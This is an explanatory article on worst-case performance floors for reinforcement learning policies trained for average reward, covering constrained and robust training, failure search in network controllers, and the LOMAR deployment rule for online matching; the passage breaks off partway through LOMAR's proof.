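# Worst-case utility floors for reinforcement learning policies trained for average reward

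## What is a worst-case floor on a learned policy?

A worst-case floor is a lower limit on how well a learned decision-making program may perform. Usually, it requires the program to earn, on every input, at least a fixed share of what an older, trusted method would have earned on that input. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The goal is normally the highest average reward, but a program with a high average can still occasionally do terribly. A floor rules out those terrible results and lets the program aim for the highest average reward within that limit.

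### States, actions, policies and episodes

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment is in some state. The agent picks an action, the environment returns a number called the reward and moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. If the agent is a program that runs a data centre's cooling plant, the state might be the temperatures, server load and outside weather, the action a set of pump speeds, and the reward the energy saved over the next five minutes. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. Researchers call the rule that gives these probabilities the dynamics, and the agent often does not know it.

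A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be a neural network or a set of hand-written if-then rules. An episode is one run of the loop from a starting state to an end, such as one day of cooling, and its total reward is the sum of its rewards. Many treatments multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1 so that they count for less, but a plain sum is enough when every episode has the same known length. Because the environment is partly random, the same policy earns different totals in different episodes. The expected total reward is the probability-weighted average of those totals, and the standard aim is to find a policy that maximizes it.

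### The floor inequality

Write y for everything in an episode that lies outside the policy's control: the weather, the order in which customers arrive, the random draws that settle how the environment responds to each action. Call y the input. Write F(π, y) for the utility of policy π on input y, which here means its total reward. The baseline policy is one that somebody already trusts. The problem is then:

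maximise E[F(π, y)] over policies π

subject to F(π, y) ≥ ρ · F(baseline, y) − s, for every input y.

The E in the top line stands for the average over inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) pose the problem this way in *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, for an agent that spends a limited budget over many rounds. Li, Yang and Ren (2023) posed it in *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees*, for matching arriving items to a fixed set of recipients. The two papers use different letters for the same inequality.

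The retained share ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 and s = 0, the learned policy must match or beat the baseline on every input, which, as Li and colleagues remark, leaves it little or no freedom. At ρ = 0, the constraint disappears, provided that utilities are never negative. The slack s is a fixed amount, in the same units as the reward, by which the policy may fall below the retained share of the baseline's reward. The slack matters most on inputs where little reward is available. If the baseline earns 3 and ρ is 0.8, the floor is 2.4, and a slack of 2 lowers it to 0.4. If the baseline earns 3,000, the same slack lowers the floor from 2,400 to 2,398.

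The constraint must hold for every input, however improbable, so an input with one chance in a billion counts as much as a typical one, and so does an input that an adversary chose. It therefore still holds if the mix of inputs changes after training, while a good average may not. The guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that each reward lies within stated bounds, and Yang and colleagues assume that utility cannot change faster than a known rate as the allocation changes.

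When utilities are non-negative, a floor measured against a baseline always has a solution, because the baseline's utility is at least ρ times itself. This need not hold when utilities are negative. If the baseline earns −10 and ρ is 0.8, the floor is −8, which the baseline does not meet. For costs, researchers reverse the inequality. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires the learned policy's cost to stay below (1 + λ) times the baseline's cost plus an allowance.

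The comparison is also hypothetical, because only one policy acts in a given episode and the baseline's reward is what it would have earned on the same input. In matching, a computer can simulate the baseline alongside the agent and compute its reward, because the same items arrive whatever the agent does. In a cooling plant, the baseline's actions would have led to different temperatures, which nobody observes. Any safeguard has to account for this hypothetical reward, whether it switches to the baseline's action or projects the agent's action onto a permitted set.

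### One bad episode in a hundred

Suppose that a baseline earns 10 in each of 100 episodes, while a learned policy earns 13 in 99 of them and 2 in the remaining one. The learned policy's average is (99 × 13 + 2) / 100 = 12.89, almost 29 percent above the baseline. With ρ = 0.8 and s = 0, the floor is 8 in every episode. The learned policy exceeds the floor by 5 in 99 episodes but falls 6 short in the other, so it violates the constraint despite its higher average. A slack of 6 would lower the floor to 2 and make the policy admissible, but it would also admit a policy that earned 2 in every episode.

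A more careful policy might earn 12.5 in each of the 99 ordinary episodes and 8 in the bad one. Its average is 12.455, lower than the earlier policy's 12.89, but it is the better choice under the floor, which rules out the earlier policy. An operator who can absorb a bad day and cares only about the yearly total has good reason to choose the earlier policy. The floor makes sense when a bad episode does harm that the average doesn't reflect, such as a breach of contract or an overheated server hall.

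A similar pattern appears in real data. Li and colleagues tested policies that recommend films to arriving users, with rewards from MovieLens ratings. A reinforcement learning policy without any safeguard earned 12.909 on average. A greedy rule, which always takes the available match with the highest reward, earned 11.000, and an optimiser with full hindsight earned 13.209. But on its worst test instance, the learned policy collected only 0.544 of the hindsight optimum, while the greedy rule never fell below 0.723. These ratios do not give the learned policy's largest shortfall against the greedy rule, because they compare each policy with the optimum and the two worst instances may be different. A test set can show that a floor fails, but it cannot prove that a floor holds for every input, because it leaves some inputs untested.

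### Four strengths of guarantee

A claim that a learned policy "keeps 80 percent of the baseline" can mean quite different things, and four versions recur in the literature. We can tell most of them apart using the hundred episodes, assuming these are equally likely and the only ones possible.

1. An expected guarantee compares averages: E[F(π, y)] ≥ ρ · E[F(baseline, y)] − s. The learned policy passes with 12.89 against 8, although it would fail a demand that the floor hold with probability 99.5 percent.
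2. A high-probability guarantee requires the floor to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.01 the learned policy passes, although one episode still ends at 2.
3. A per-episode guarantee is the floor inequality itself, applied to the final total of every episode. A policy that always finishes on 13 passes, although halfway through it may have earned only 1 when the baseline has 5, which is below the running floor of 4.
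4. An anytime guarantee applies the inequality to the running totals at every step of every episode.

The anytime guarantee implies the per-episode one, because it covers every step, including the last. The per-episode guarantee implies both the expected and high-probability ones, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose the baseline earns 1 in each of 99 episodes and 1,000 in the hundredth, while the learned policy earns 1 in each of the first 99 and nothing in the hundredth. The learned policy meets the floor with probability 99 percent, but it averages only 0.99 per episode, compared with 10.99 for the baseline. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a suitable limit on expected cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set, but that the two limits are not equivalent.

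A high-probability guarantee needs to specify what the probability refers to. It may be the chance of drawing a bad episode, or the chance that misleading data produced a bad policy. In the second case, the guaranteed quantity is often itself an average. A floor that holds "with probability 1" is close to a per-episode guarantee, but it still depends on an assumed distribution of inputs. It can fail if the real distribution gives positive probability to inputs that the assumed one ruled out.

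Yang and colleagues (2023) sorted earlier work by these strengths and placed constrained and conservative reinforcement learning, which limit a cost or a loss relative to a baseline, among the expected and high-probability guarantees. Methods that combine learned advice with a trusted algorithm guaranteed performance in every episode, but only with known dynamics. Their anytime constraint covers unknown dynamics but requires assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves. Its allowance grows by a fixed amount with each step, so it is tight early in an episode and looser later.

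### Relative floors, absolute floors and the best worst case

A floor can be set without a baseline. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint, all of which compare a cost or a probability with a threshold that the designer supplies. The analogue for rewards would be an absolute floor, such as F(π, y) ≥ 8. No policy can meet this floor on a quiet day when even perfect foresight earns 3, and on a busy day when the baseline earns 100, the learned policy can meet it while earning 92 less than the baseline. A relative floor avoids both problems because it changes with the input. Absolute limits still suit physical hazards, since a server overheats at the same temperature whatever the old controller would have done.

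A floor is also different from maximising the worst case, where the aim is the policy whose poorest result is as high as possible. Suppose there are only two kinds of day:

| | Busy day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 1.2 |
| Floor at ρ = 0.8, s = 0 | 40 | 0.96 |
| Policy A | 100 | 1 |
| Policy B | 20 | 2 |

Maximising the worst case selects policy B, because the worst case is a quiet day, when policy B earns 2 and policy A earns 1. The loss of 80 on busy days does not affect the choice. The floor allows policy A but excludes policy B, which earns less than half of what the baseline earns on a busy day.

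*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a hybrid training method that maximises ordinary return while requiring that the worst-case return never drop from one version of the policy to the next. This condition compares only the two versions' worst cases, whereas the floor inequality compares two policies input by input. A new policy could therefore satisfy the condition while doing much worse than the old one on inputs that were never the worst.

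### From the baseline to the optimum

A share of the baseline is worth something only if the baseline is. For some baselines, theory gives a measure of this, the competitive ratio. It applies to online algorithms, which must decide as the input arrives, without knowledge of what comes next. Fahrbach, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching*, call an algorithm Γ-competitive if, on any instance, its expected utility is at least Γ times what an optimiser with full hindsight would earn. Write c for this ratio and OPT(y) for the optimiser's utility. If the learned policy satisfies the floor with s = 0, then on every input

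F(π, y) ≥ ρ · F(baseline, y) ≥ ρc · OPT(y).

The learned policy therefore has a competitive ratio of at least ρc, under the same assumptions that gave the baseline its ratio c. With positive slack s, the same two steps give a floor of ρc · OPT(y) − s. In the budget problem, Yang and colleagues let the number of rounds grow without limit, so the fixed slack divided by the number of rounds tends to zero.

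Online matching provides real values of c. In display advertising, page views arrive one at a time, and each is worth a different amount to each advertiser. Under an assumption called free disposal, an advertiser may receive several views, but only the most valuable one counts. The greedy rule then has c = 1/2. Fahrbach and colleagues were the first to beat it, with 0.5086. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi proved the best current figure, 0.556195, in *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55* (November 2026). A policy that keeps 80 percent of the greedy rule's utility is therefore guaranteed 0.4 of the optimum, and one that keeps 80 percent of the newer algorithm's utility is guaranteed about 0.445. Because the newer algorithm makes random choices, both its ratio and the 0.445 guarantee hold for every input on average over those choices.

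Without free disposal, the chain can fail to give any positive guarantee. Fahrbach and colleagues show this with one advertiser who can take one view. The first view is worth 1, and the second is worth either 0 or an arbitrarily large W. An algorithm that declines the first view earns nothing if the second is worth 0, while one that accepts it earns only 1 if the second is worth W. No positive c works in both cases, so without further assumptions every baseline has c = 0, and any guarantee derived from the baseline's c is also 0. The floor still holds, but it protects only against doing much worse than the baseline, which may itself perform very badly.

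Much of the related work on learning-augmented algorithms, which use fallible predictions, compares performance directly with the optimum rather than with a baseline. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), defines robustness as a bound that holds for every instance and every prediction, however wrong. The survey adds that an algorithm may accept a weaker bound than the best one available without predictions in exchange for better results when the predictions are good. Choosing ρ below 1 makes the same trade-off.

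### Where the problem arises

Data-centre cooling is the usual example, because the old controllers work and a failure is expensive. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system at Google that chose cooling actions every five minutes and saved around 30 percent of cooling energy on average. The site's existing rules could take over if needed, and the engineers deliberately limited the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because public sources leave open whether the controller was a predictive one. It does count two live experiments on commercial buildings, in which the learned controller hands control back to the building's rule-based sequence when no available action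 is safe. For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a policy that learned from recorded data and then ran in production. The Google system and the buildings' controller combine fixed safety limits with a fallback, which resembles a floor but does not guarantee a share of what the old controller would have achieved.

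The same problem arises when energy is limited. Yang and colleagues consider an operator who runs AI models on stored renewable power and can answer each request with either a larger, more accurate model or a smaller one that uses less energy. A learned scheduler that uses up the battery early looks good until there is no sun to recharge it, when a baseline that had used less energy would still have some left.

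In the most general case, a new policy replaces one already in use. Li and colleagues suggest treating the existing policy as the baseline and accepting the new one only if it earns at least ρ times as much. A firm that sets ρ = 0.95 and s = 0 accepts that, on any one instance, the new policy may earn up to 5 percent less than the old one would have.

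## Why does training for average reward not secure a floor?

An average weights each input by its probability, so a large loss on a rare input barely lowers it. Suppose that a policy earns 10 on every input, and that a change to the policy would gain g on ordinary inputs and lose L on a rare one with probability p. The change raises the average whenever

(1 − p) · g > p · L.

With p = 0.001 and g = 0.01, this holds for any L below 9.99. Training for average reward therefore favours a policy that loses almost all the reward on the rare input to gain a tenth of a percent on the others.

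A policy that detected the rare input in time could avoid this trade by acting differently there, but often it can't. For example, a cooling controller can't detect at noon that a pump will fail at three. A neural network also computes its actions in all states from the same weights, so an update that improves its actions in common states can make them worse in rare ones. Training may also never include the rare input. If the input has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in each episode, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 training episodes will not include it. The policy's response to it then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

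When a task has no natural end, reward is also averaged over time. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, define average reward as the long-run limit of expected total reward divided by the number of steps. If a system otherwise earns a steady reward, one hour of complete failure every year lowers its average by about 0.01 percent.

The problem gets worse if bad episodes become more common after training. The learned policy in the earlier example earned 13 in ordinary episodes and 2 in bad ones, while the baseline earned 10 in both. If a share q of episodes are bad, the learned policy averages 13 − 11q. If q rises from 0.01, as in the example, to 0.3, this average falls to 9.7, and the learned policy is worse than the baseline even on average. The policy was trained for the old value of q, which does not guarantee that it will perform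 well at a new one.

### Searching for failures and repairing them

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, measured how much three learned network controllers can lose. Sage sets the rate at which a computer sends data, Pensieve picks the quality of each chunk of a streamed video, and Park assigns incoming jobs to servers. The researchers' system, ReGuard, searches for conditions in which a controller does badly although some other method does well. It measures this by regret:

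R(e) = max over π′ in Π of J(π′; e) − J(π; e).

Here e is a scenario (a sequence of conditions such as bandwidth and packet loss), J is the expected reward in that scenario, and Π is a set of reference policies. Searching only for low reward would mostly find outages in which every policy fails.

A second reinforcement learning program searches by picking the network conditions step by step, within limits that the operator sets, and its reward increases with the regret. For Sage, ReGuard runs three conventional algorithms under identical conditions and uses the best as the reference. For Park, it does the same with three simple dispatch rules, and for Pensieve, it tries every sequence of quality levels over the next few chunks.

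On ordinary traffic, Sage fell 1.7 percent short of its reference and Park 0.3 percent. In the scenarios that ReGuard found, Sage's average shortfall was 63.8 percent and Park's was 43.5 percent. On a fast link with intermittent packet loss, for example, Sage cut its sending rate so sharply that it delivered 94 percent less data than BBR, a conventional algorithm. Park sent 76.3 percent of all jobs to a single slow server, compared with 5.6 percent on ordinary workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98 percent of the steps.

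ReGuard then compares the controller's decisions with the reference's and labels each state where they differ by whether the controller should have backed off or pushed harder. A rule learner condenses these labels into threshold rules. One rule for Park applies when a small job arrives, slow server 1 has a backlog and fast server 9 would stay lightly loaded. When a rule matches at run time, ReGuard shifts the action by a bounded amount or rules out some choices. Otherwise, it leaves the controller's action unchanged. The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 percent of the gap in the worst scenarios and also narrowed the small gap on ordinary traffic.

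Retraining did less well. In an earlier version of the paper, Hè and colleagues compared the two remedies on a normalised gap, where lower is better:

| Sage | Worst scenarios found | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.288 | 0.009 |
| ReGuard's rules | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Retraining on all scenario types | 0.141 | 0.136 |

Retraining halved the loss in the worst scenarios but made the loss on ordinary traffic fifteen times larger, another example of the shared-weights problem. For Pensieve, training on progressively harder scenarios more than doubled the gap in the worst scenarios.

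The repairs help, but they do not secure a floor. When the researchers ran the search again on the protected version of Sage, it found scenarios that the first rules had missed, with an average gap of 15.3 percent. Two more rounds reduced this to 3.8 percent. A small gap in the last round may mean that few failures remain, or that the search is no longer good at finding them.

ReGuard does come with a theorem, but it concerns the search. If ê is the scenario found, then

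R(ê) ≥ max over e of R(e) − ε − δ,

where ε is the error of the search and δ is the error of the reference policy at the true worst scenario. The result certifies that the controller is at least as bad as the search has found. To protect anyone, the inequality has to run the other way: the true worst regret is at most R(ê) + ε + δ. With proven values for ε and δ, an operator could apply this to the repaired controller and obtain a floor with ρ = 1 and slack R(ê) + ε + δ, relative to any baseline in Π. (Even this floor would hold only on average over whatever randomness remains within a scenario.) But Hè and colleagues assume a search error of at most ε and do not claim that any particular learning algorithm achieves it.

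Random testing can at least bound how often a policy violates the floor. If 3,000 independently drawn episodes all meet the floor, the chance of a violation per episode is below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is a high-probability guarantee, and it holds only while episodes come from the same distribution.

### A limit on average cost

A more direct remedy is to write the limit into the training problem. In a constrained Markov decision process, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the agent must solve

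maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the budget. The usual method replaces the constraint with a penalty:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which goes up if the measured average cost exceeds d and down if it is lower.

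A policy whose episodes have a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability has an average cost of 1. It therefore satisfies a limit of d = 1, although half of its episodes exceed that limit. The multiplier does not increase in response, because its update depends only on J_C − d, which is zero here.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The costliest tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, depending on the algorithm and task. Averaging only partly explains this, because the mean cost over all episodes was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. In the ninth, the mean was 19 and the costliest tenth averaged 139, but that policy earned a return of only 2.9 on a task where three of the other algorithms earned about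 25.

Constraining the tail instead of the mean did not help on the navigation task with dense hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, and in all four the return fell towards zero while cost in the costliest tenth of episodes stayed above roughly 130. Yet on two simulated locomotion tasks, several methods, including plain Lagrangian training with a budget set lower than the real one, brought the tail within budget and kept a good return. They argue that the tail can be controlled where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of tasks and, in places, on a single training run.

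Other formulations tighten the constraint. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost along an episode instead of the sum, but still uses multipliers to penalise violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy chosen during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit, though individual episodes may still exceed it.

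Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur, not only at the start. Suppose the limit is 1 and a fair coin toss decides whether an episode costs 0 or 2. If the toss comes at the first step, the bad outcome violates the constraint as soon as the coin lands. If it comes after the last decision, the expected cost stays at 1 until the end, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though an episode can still cost 2.

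Gan and Mandal also show that a policy with limits on its future cost may need memory. In one example, two starting states lead to the same third state, where an action gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. One starting state allows no future cost, while the other allows 1. A policy that looks only at the present state must always refuse the action, so it gets no reward. A policy that remembers where it started can take the action half of the time. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but they give an efficient algorithm for near-optimal policies with memory, provided that the model is known and small violations of the limits are acceptable. A utility floor requires memory for a similar reason, since whether an action risks breaching the floor depends on how much reward the policy has already received.

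One could also try to express the floor itself as a cost. Let the cost of an episode be its shortfall,

max(0, ρ · F(baseline, y) − s − F(π, y)),

and set d = 0. This cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the floor holds with probability 1. On paper, that closes the loophole. In training, it causes trouble. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the constrained problem is equivalent to one in which the multipliers range over a bounded set, but they assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit. No policy can have an average shortfall below zero, so their result does not apply. Nor can any finite number of training episodes confirm that an average is exactly zero.

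### Training for the worst case

Robust training drops the assumption that the agent knows the conditions it will face. The designer specifies a set U of possible models, and the agent solves

max over π, min over m in U, of J(π; m).

The models may differ in their dynamics or in their rewards. Liu and colleagues study uncertain utility. They define U as the set of all utility functions whose parameters lie within some distance of an estimate. The user chooses that distance, and the choice matters a great deal.

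Suppose that conditions differ from the estimate by an amount u, and that one policy earns 12 − 4u while another earns 8 − u. If the set U allows u up to 1, the worst cases are 8 and 7, so robust training picks the first policy. If U allows u up to 2, the worst cases are 4 and 6, so it picks the second. If the estimate is in fact correct and u is 0, the wider set leaves the operator with a reward of 8 instead of 12. A narrower set avoids that loss but gives no guarantee for values of u outside it.

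A policy with a good worst case can also do worse than the baseline on some inputs. In the earlier example of busy and quiet days, the policy with the best worst case earned less than half of the baseline's reward on busy days. To prevent this, the comparison with the baseline has to go inside the minimum, an approach called robust regret that is used for policies learned from recorded data. J(π; m) is also an average over episodes, so a single episode can go badly even under a model the designer foresaw.

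Much of the experimental work concerns an adversary who leaves the environment alone but alters what the agent observes, by at most a set amount per step. One early approach, SA-Reg, penalises a policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly. Another trains the policy and a learned attacker in turn, which roughly doubles the computation and the data required. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoided the second learner with a method called WocaR-RL. It estimates the value of a policy under attack by assuming that, at each future step, the adversary induces the worst action it can:

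Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and A_adv(s′) the set of actions that a permitted change of observation could cause the policy to take. Training then maximises a weighted sum of ordinary and worst-case value. On a simulated walking robot, WocaR-RL earned 20 percent more reward than the best earlier method under the strongest attack, using about half the training data. But the weights are fixed in advance, and no weight corresponds to a stated minimum.

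### A constraint on the worst-case return

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* replaces the fixed weight with a constraint. Write π^wc for policy π when the strongest permitted adversary alters its observations, and π_k for the policy after k updates. The variant already described, which requires that the worst-case return never drop, is called RaC-Mono. At each update, it solves

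maximise J(π) subject to J(π^wc) ≥ J(π_k^wc).

Measuring J(π^wc) directly would require training a new attacker for every candidate policy, so the method uses a lower bound that it can estimate from data already collected:

J(π^wc) − J(π_k^wc) ≥ C(π),

C(π) = E[A_wc] / (1 − γ) − α · E[D(π, π^wc)] − γα · E[D(π, π_k)].

A_wc measures how much better an action is, under attack, than what the current policy would do. D is the total variation distance between the action probabilities of two policies. The second term is large if an attack changes the policy's actions a lot, and the third is large if the update changes them a lot. Any policy with C(π) ≥ 0 meets the real constraint.

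After each batch of data, the program adjusts the policy's parameters θ and the multiplier λ, with step sizes ν₁ and ν₂:

θ ← θ + ν₁ · (∇J + λ∇C)

λ ← max(0, λ − ν₂ · C).

When C is negative, λ increases and the next update puts more weight on robustness; when C is positive, λ decreases. Earlier methods with a fixed weight are equivalent to holding λ constant.

The bound is sound but very loose. The factor α equals 2 · max|A_wc| / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1 in absolute value, α is 20,000, while the first term of C is at most 100. An average distance of 0.005 between the attacked and unattacked policies is then enough to cancel the largest possible gain. Even the current policy can fail the test, because the left side of the inequality is zero when π = π_k, so C(π_k) cannot be positive and may well be negative. Zhang and Ross had found the same weakness in the older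 bounds that this kind of argument builds on. When rescaled to average reward per step, those bounds fall to minus infinity as γ approaches 1.

In practice, therefore, the method relaxes the bound. It drops the third term, relying on the training algorithm to keep successive policies close together, and replaces the true maximum of |A_wc| with the largest value in the current batch. The paper proves that if the new policy satisfies the constraint without the third term, the return under attack may still fall by up to γα · E[D(π_{k+1}, π_k)]. In the same example, an average distance of 0.01 between successive policies permits a drop of 198 in a single update.

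Two further variants, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, limit the gap between the attacked and unattacked returns to a fraction η of the current return. Their surrogates come from two earlier methods, SA-Reg and Radial. The experiments covered three simulated robots, with 2,328 attackers trained against each method on each robot. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across three families of attack.

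| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
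| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

A constrained method has the highest return under attack on every robot, and on Walker2d, RaC-SA improves on SA-Reg almost tenfold. RaC-Mono is less convincing, roughly matching WocaR-RL with SA-Reg on two robots and doing much worse on Walker2d. This may be because its constraint compares each policy only with the previous one, which is poor early in training, so doing no worse than it guarantees little.

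The figures also show that a policy can fall well short of a constraint it was trained to meet. For Hopper, the reported RaC-SA policy had a tolerance of η = 20 percent, but its return fell by 53 percent under attack. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the constraint applies to discounted return during training and the table gives undiscounted return afterwards. Still, an operator told to expect a drop of at most 20 percent would be surprised. A tighter tolerance was not reliably safer either. At 10 percent, RaC-Radial earned 888 on HalfCheetah under one family of attacks, compared with 4,680 at 20 percent. A floor concerns the worst episodes, but all of these returns are interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of episodes to reduce noise. That is sensible for most purposes, but not for checking a floor.

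### Penalties and permitted actions

A multiplier penalizes violations, but at any finite λ some violations gain more reward than the penalty takes away. At λ = 5, an action that breaks the limit by 1 and gains 6 in reward still comes out ahead by 1. Raising λ changes which violations are worthwhile, but this happens only after violations have shown up in the data, and only to the extent that they move an average. The surrogate adds its own error, and so does the neural network, which may not find the best policy for the current λ. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, with neural networks, Lagrangian training does not guarantee even the limit on the mean.

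The alternative is to restrict what the policy can do. Before each step, a separate calculation finds the actions after which the floor can still be met, and the policy must choose one of them. If at least one action is permitted at the start, and every permitted action leads to a state where at least one action is again permitted, then the floor holds at the end of every episode. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so it also applies to a badly trained network and to inputs that never occurred in training.

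Restricting actions at run time guarantees a floor only if the permitted set is derived from assumptions about the environment, including what the baseline could still earn in the rest of the episode. ReGuard also restricts actions at run time, and can bar Park from using certain servers, but it learned its restrictions from examples of failure and permits every action when no rule matches.

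## How can a deployment rule keep every episode above the floor?

A deployment rule checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a breach of the floor. To do this, the rule needs a record of how the baseline would be doing. In online matching, the agent's actions do not affect what arrives, so the rule can simulate the baseline on the same arrivals and record its choices, its total reward and the slots it has filled. The baseline's choices affect the real episode only when the rule falls back on them.

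### Why comparing running totals fails

The obvious rule can fail with only two items. It lets the learned policy act as long as the agent's total stays at or above ρ times the baseline's total so far, minus s, and otherwise takes the baseline's action. Suppose a recipient has one free slot, ρ is 0.6 and s is 0. An item worth 4 arrives, then one worth 10. The baseline accepts only items worth at least 5, so it waits for the second.

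The baseline earns nothing from the first item, so the running floor is still 0 and the naive rule lets the learned policy take that item, worth 4. The baseline then takes the item worth 10, which raises the floor to 6. The agent has earned 4 and has no free slot, so it can't copy the baseline and ends the episode 2 below the floor. It was ahead after the first item only because it had used a slot that the baseline still had.

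Li and colleagues trace the naive rule to earlier work on conservative exploration, in which an agent tries unfamiliar actions while keeping its total reward close to a baseline's. The rule is sound if the agent can always copy the baseline's next action and earn the same reward w. Copying then raises the agent's total by w and the floor by only ρw, so an agent that meets the floor now can keep meeting it. The rule can fail when earlier actions can make the baseline's next action impossible or less rewarding.

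### A reservation for what the baseline could still earn

LOMAR, the matching method that Li and colleagues published in 2023, adds a reservation to the comparison. Write R for the agent's total before the current item and w for the item's value to the recipient that the learned policy has picked. Write R_b for the baseline's total including its own choice for the current item. For each recipient, count the slots that the agent would have used after this match, subtract the slots that the baseline has used, and replace a negative result with zero. The sum over recipients is the surplus. Finally, let W be the highest value that any item can have. LOMAR allows the learned choice if

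R + w ≥ ρ · (R_b + W · surplus) − s.

The term W · surplus is the reservation. Each surplus slot is one that the baseline could still fill and the agent could not, and the most that the baseline could earn from it is W. If recipients have different maximum values, each surplus slot counts at its own recipient's maximum. (The condition as printed in the paper lacks the plus sign after the baseline's reward, but the proof includes it.)

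In the example, W is 10 and taking the 4 creates a surplus of one slot. At ρ = 0.6 the condition requires 4 ≥ 0.6 × (0 + 10) = 6, which is false, so the agent follows the baseline, waits, and takes the 10. At ρ = 0.4 the condition requires 4 ≥ 4, so the agent may take the 4, and it ends the episode exactly on the floor. A slack of 2 would also let it take the 4 at ρ = 0.6.

LOMAR does not forecast the second item's value. Its guarantee must hold for every input, so at ρ = 0.6 it blocks the item worth 4 in case a more valuable one follows. If the second item had been worth 1 instead of 10, LOMAR would still have blocked the first. The baseline would have declined both items, and the agent would have finished with nothing, although the naive rule would have earned it 4 without any breach.

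The learned policy's freedom depends heavily on W, the operator's upper bound on the worth of an item. If W is 20, the condition at ρ = 0.4 becomes 4 ≥ 8, and the agent can't take the first item even though the second turns out to be worth 10. If the operator has no bound, Li and colleagues set W to infinity. The agent then can't use more of a recipient's slots than the baseline has, but it can still decline an item that the baseline accepts and fill the slot later with a better one. Their film experiments used ten films, each available once, and a W of 5. The greedy baseline earned 11 per episode, or about 1.1 per film, so the rule reserved 5 for a slot that usually brought in far less.

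The rule is also strictest at the start of an episode. Suppose that the baseline is greedy, s is 0, and the learned policy would give the first item to a different recipient. Its choice is worth w, the greedy choice is worth at least w, and W is at least w, so the right side of the condition is at least 2ρw. For any ρ above one half, the condition fails. Declining the item also fails, because it leaves the agent with 0 against a positive floor. The agent therefore has to copy the greedy rule until it has built up some reward. Slack helps because it can let the learned policy deviate from the baseline before then.

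### Why the guarantee holds

The proof shows that one inequality holds after every item. Write D for the reservation as it stands after the agent's actual choice, with R and R_b now both including the current item. The claim is that

R ≥ ρ · (R_b + D) − s.

Before the first item, all three totals are zero and the inequality is 0 ≥ −s. Suppose it holds before some later item. If LOMAR allows the learned choice, the inequality still holds, because it is the condition LOMAR has just checked. If LOMAR blocks the learned choice, there are three possibilities.

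1. The baseline picks a recipient that still has a free slot in the real episode. The agent makes the same match and both totals rise by the item's value w. Both have used one more slot, so D stays the same. The left side rises by w and the right side by ρw, which is no larger.
2. The baseline picks a recipient whose slots the agent has already filled. The agent skips the item and earns nothing, while the baseline earns w. But the baseline had a free slot there and the agent had none, so the agent had a surplus of at least one. The baseline's match reduces that surplus by one and D by W. The right side changes by ρ · (w − W), which is zero or negative.
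3. The baseline skips the item. The agent skips it too, and nothing changes.

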